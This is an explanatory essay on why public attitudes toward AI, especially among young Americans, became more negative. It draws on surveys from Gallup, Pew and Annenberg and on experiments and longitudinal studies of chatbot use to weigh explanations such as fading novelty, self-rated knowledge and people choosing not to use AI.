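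The novelty of AI may have worn off for some young people. In a month-long trial, people gradually found chatbots that tried to build a relationship with them less engaging, but judged them about as useful as before (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025)).

The same people grew slightly fonder of chatbots that acted distant, so repeated use does not always lead to boredom. Fading novelty also can't explain why excitement fell among people who rarely use AI, or why anger rose.

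### Self-rated knowledge

According to Gallup, people in every age group became more negative about AI even as they became more familiar with it. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, the share of adults who called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026.

This can be consistent with the 2024 round, in which more knowledgeable people were generally less concerned about AI. The 2024 result compares different people at one time, while the later change is a shift across the whole population. A six-point rise in knowledge is also too small to have much effect. Even if each newly knowledgeable person had become 30 points less likely to answer "more harm", the national figure would have fallen by only about 2 points (6% of 30). Whatever made people more negative could easily have outweighed that.

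The link was also weak among adults who rated their knowledge highest. In 2024, 9% of adults called themselves extremely knowledgeable. Gallup reported at the time that 31% of this group saw more harm than good in AI, the same share as among the whole public. The main difference was that they were more likely to see more good than harm (22%, compared with 13%).

People rated their own knowledge of AI, and some of that knowledge may have come from news about layoffs or data centers rather than from using AI. In Pew's February survey, 66% of young adults had heard a lot about chatbots, about twice the share who used one daily.

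### Whether people who dislike AI avoid it

Using AI daily may make people like it more, or people who already like AI may be more likely to use it daily. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations, as *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) acknowledges in its own analysis of AI use and attitudes.

There is good evidence that many people avoid chatbots by choice. In a Pew Research Center survey, six in ten adults who don't use them gave lack of interest as a major reason. Concerns about privacy and accuracy came next, and fewer than a third said not knowing how to use a chatbot was a major reason. About seven in ten thought they were unlikely to start within a year.

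Choice may matter even more among young people. Fortune (2026) reported that in a survey of more than 5,000 consumers by the research firm Numerator, 57% of Gen Z non-users were not open to adopting AI, compared with 32% of baby boomers. An older person may not use AI because the occasion hasn't come up, but a 20-year-old whose friends and classmates all use it has probably decided not to. That could explain why so many young non-users are angry.

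Annenberg's two surveys hint that some people with negative views of AI stopped using it. Between spring and summer, the share of adults who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. Negative views rose from 46% to 54% among non-users and fell from 47% to 40% among light users, but did not rise among adults overall. This pattern would appear if some unhappy light users stopped using AI without changing their opinion. However, the shifts are small enough to be due to chance, and Annenberg has not published how views changed among the people who started or stopped using AI.

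### Experiments and studies that follow the same people

Experiments can separate the effect of using AI from people's choice to use it, because researchers decide who uses it. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an online experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom. Using generative AI made participants' attitudes toward it more positive and did not make them feel that their jobs were at greater risk.

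Studies that follow people for longer also give little support to the idea that using AI makes people like it less. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. They came to see it as more competent and useful, and felt closer to it, largely because of repeated contact and not because it had personal information about them. The researchers work for Google DeepMind, which develops AI. Every participant used a chatbot, so the study can't compare them with people who didn't.

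Researchers surveyed employees at a state transportation department before and after an eight-week introduction to generative AI that included training. Very few went from "Champions" of the technology to "Skeptics", according to *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026).

The longest of these studies, Suh, Hadley and Saha's *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), surveyed 114 adults in 2024 and again in August 2025. Those with stronger motives for using AI in 2024 tended to report more problematic use in 2025, meaning use that was hard to control and interfered with their lives. Using AI to manage feelings or work through difficulties accounted for most of the link. This result does not show that using AI makes people dislike it, because people can struggle to control their use without disliking AI. The participants had all volunteered for an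 earlier experiment on using AI socially and emotionally, so they may have been unusually open to it.

People can also grow more willing to use AI without coming to approve of it. In experiments from *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. Someone could make that choice and still think AI is bad for friendship.

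These studies suggest that using AI tends to make people a little more comfortable with it, at least at first. None of them focused on young Americans, and a few days or weeks with a chatbot may not have the same effect as years of using one at school and work. But if the finding holds for young adults, their use of AI is unlikely to have caused the youth gap.

Becoming more comfortable with a chatbot may not make people much more comfortable with AI in general. In *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues (2025) found that people who talked to a chatbot enjoyed it more and feared it less, while becoming more realistic about its abilities. They also became less afraid of AI in some familiar uses, such as medicine, but their hopes for what AI could do for society did not change.

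A young adult can find a chatbot useful every day and still tell Gallup that AI does more harm than good, because Gallup's harm question is about AI in general, not the respondent's own chatbot. In Pew's February survey, 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it, with little difference by age. Yet 40% of adults expected AI to be bad for society.
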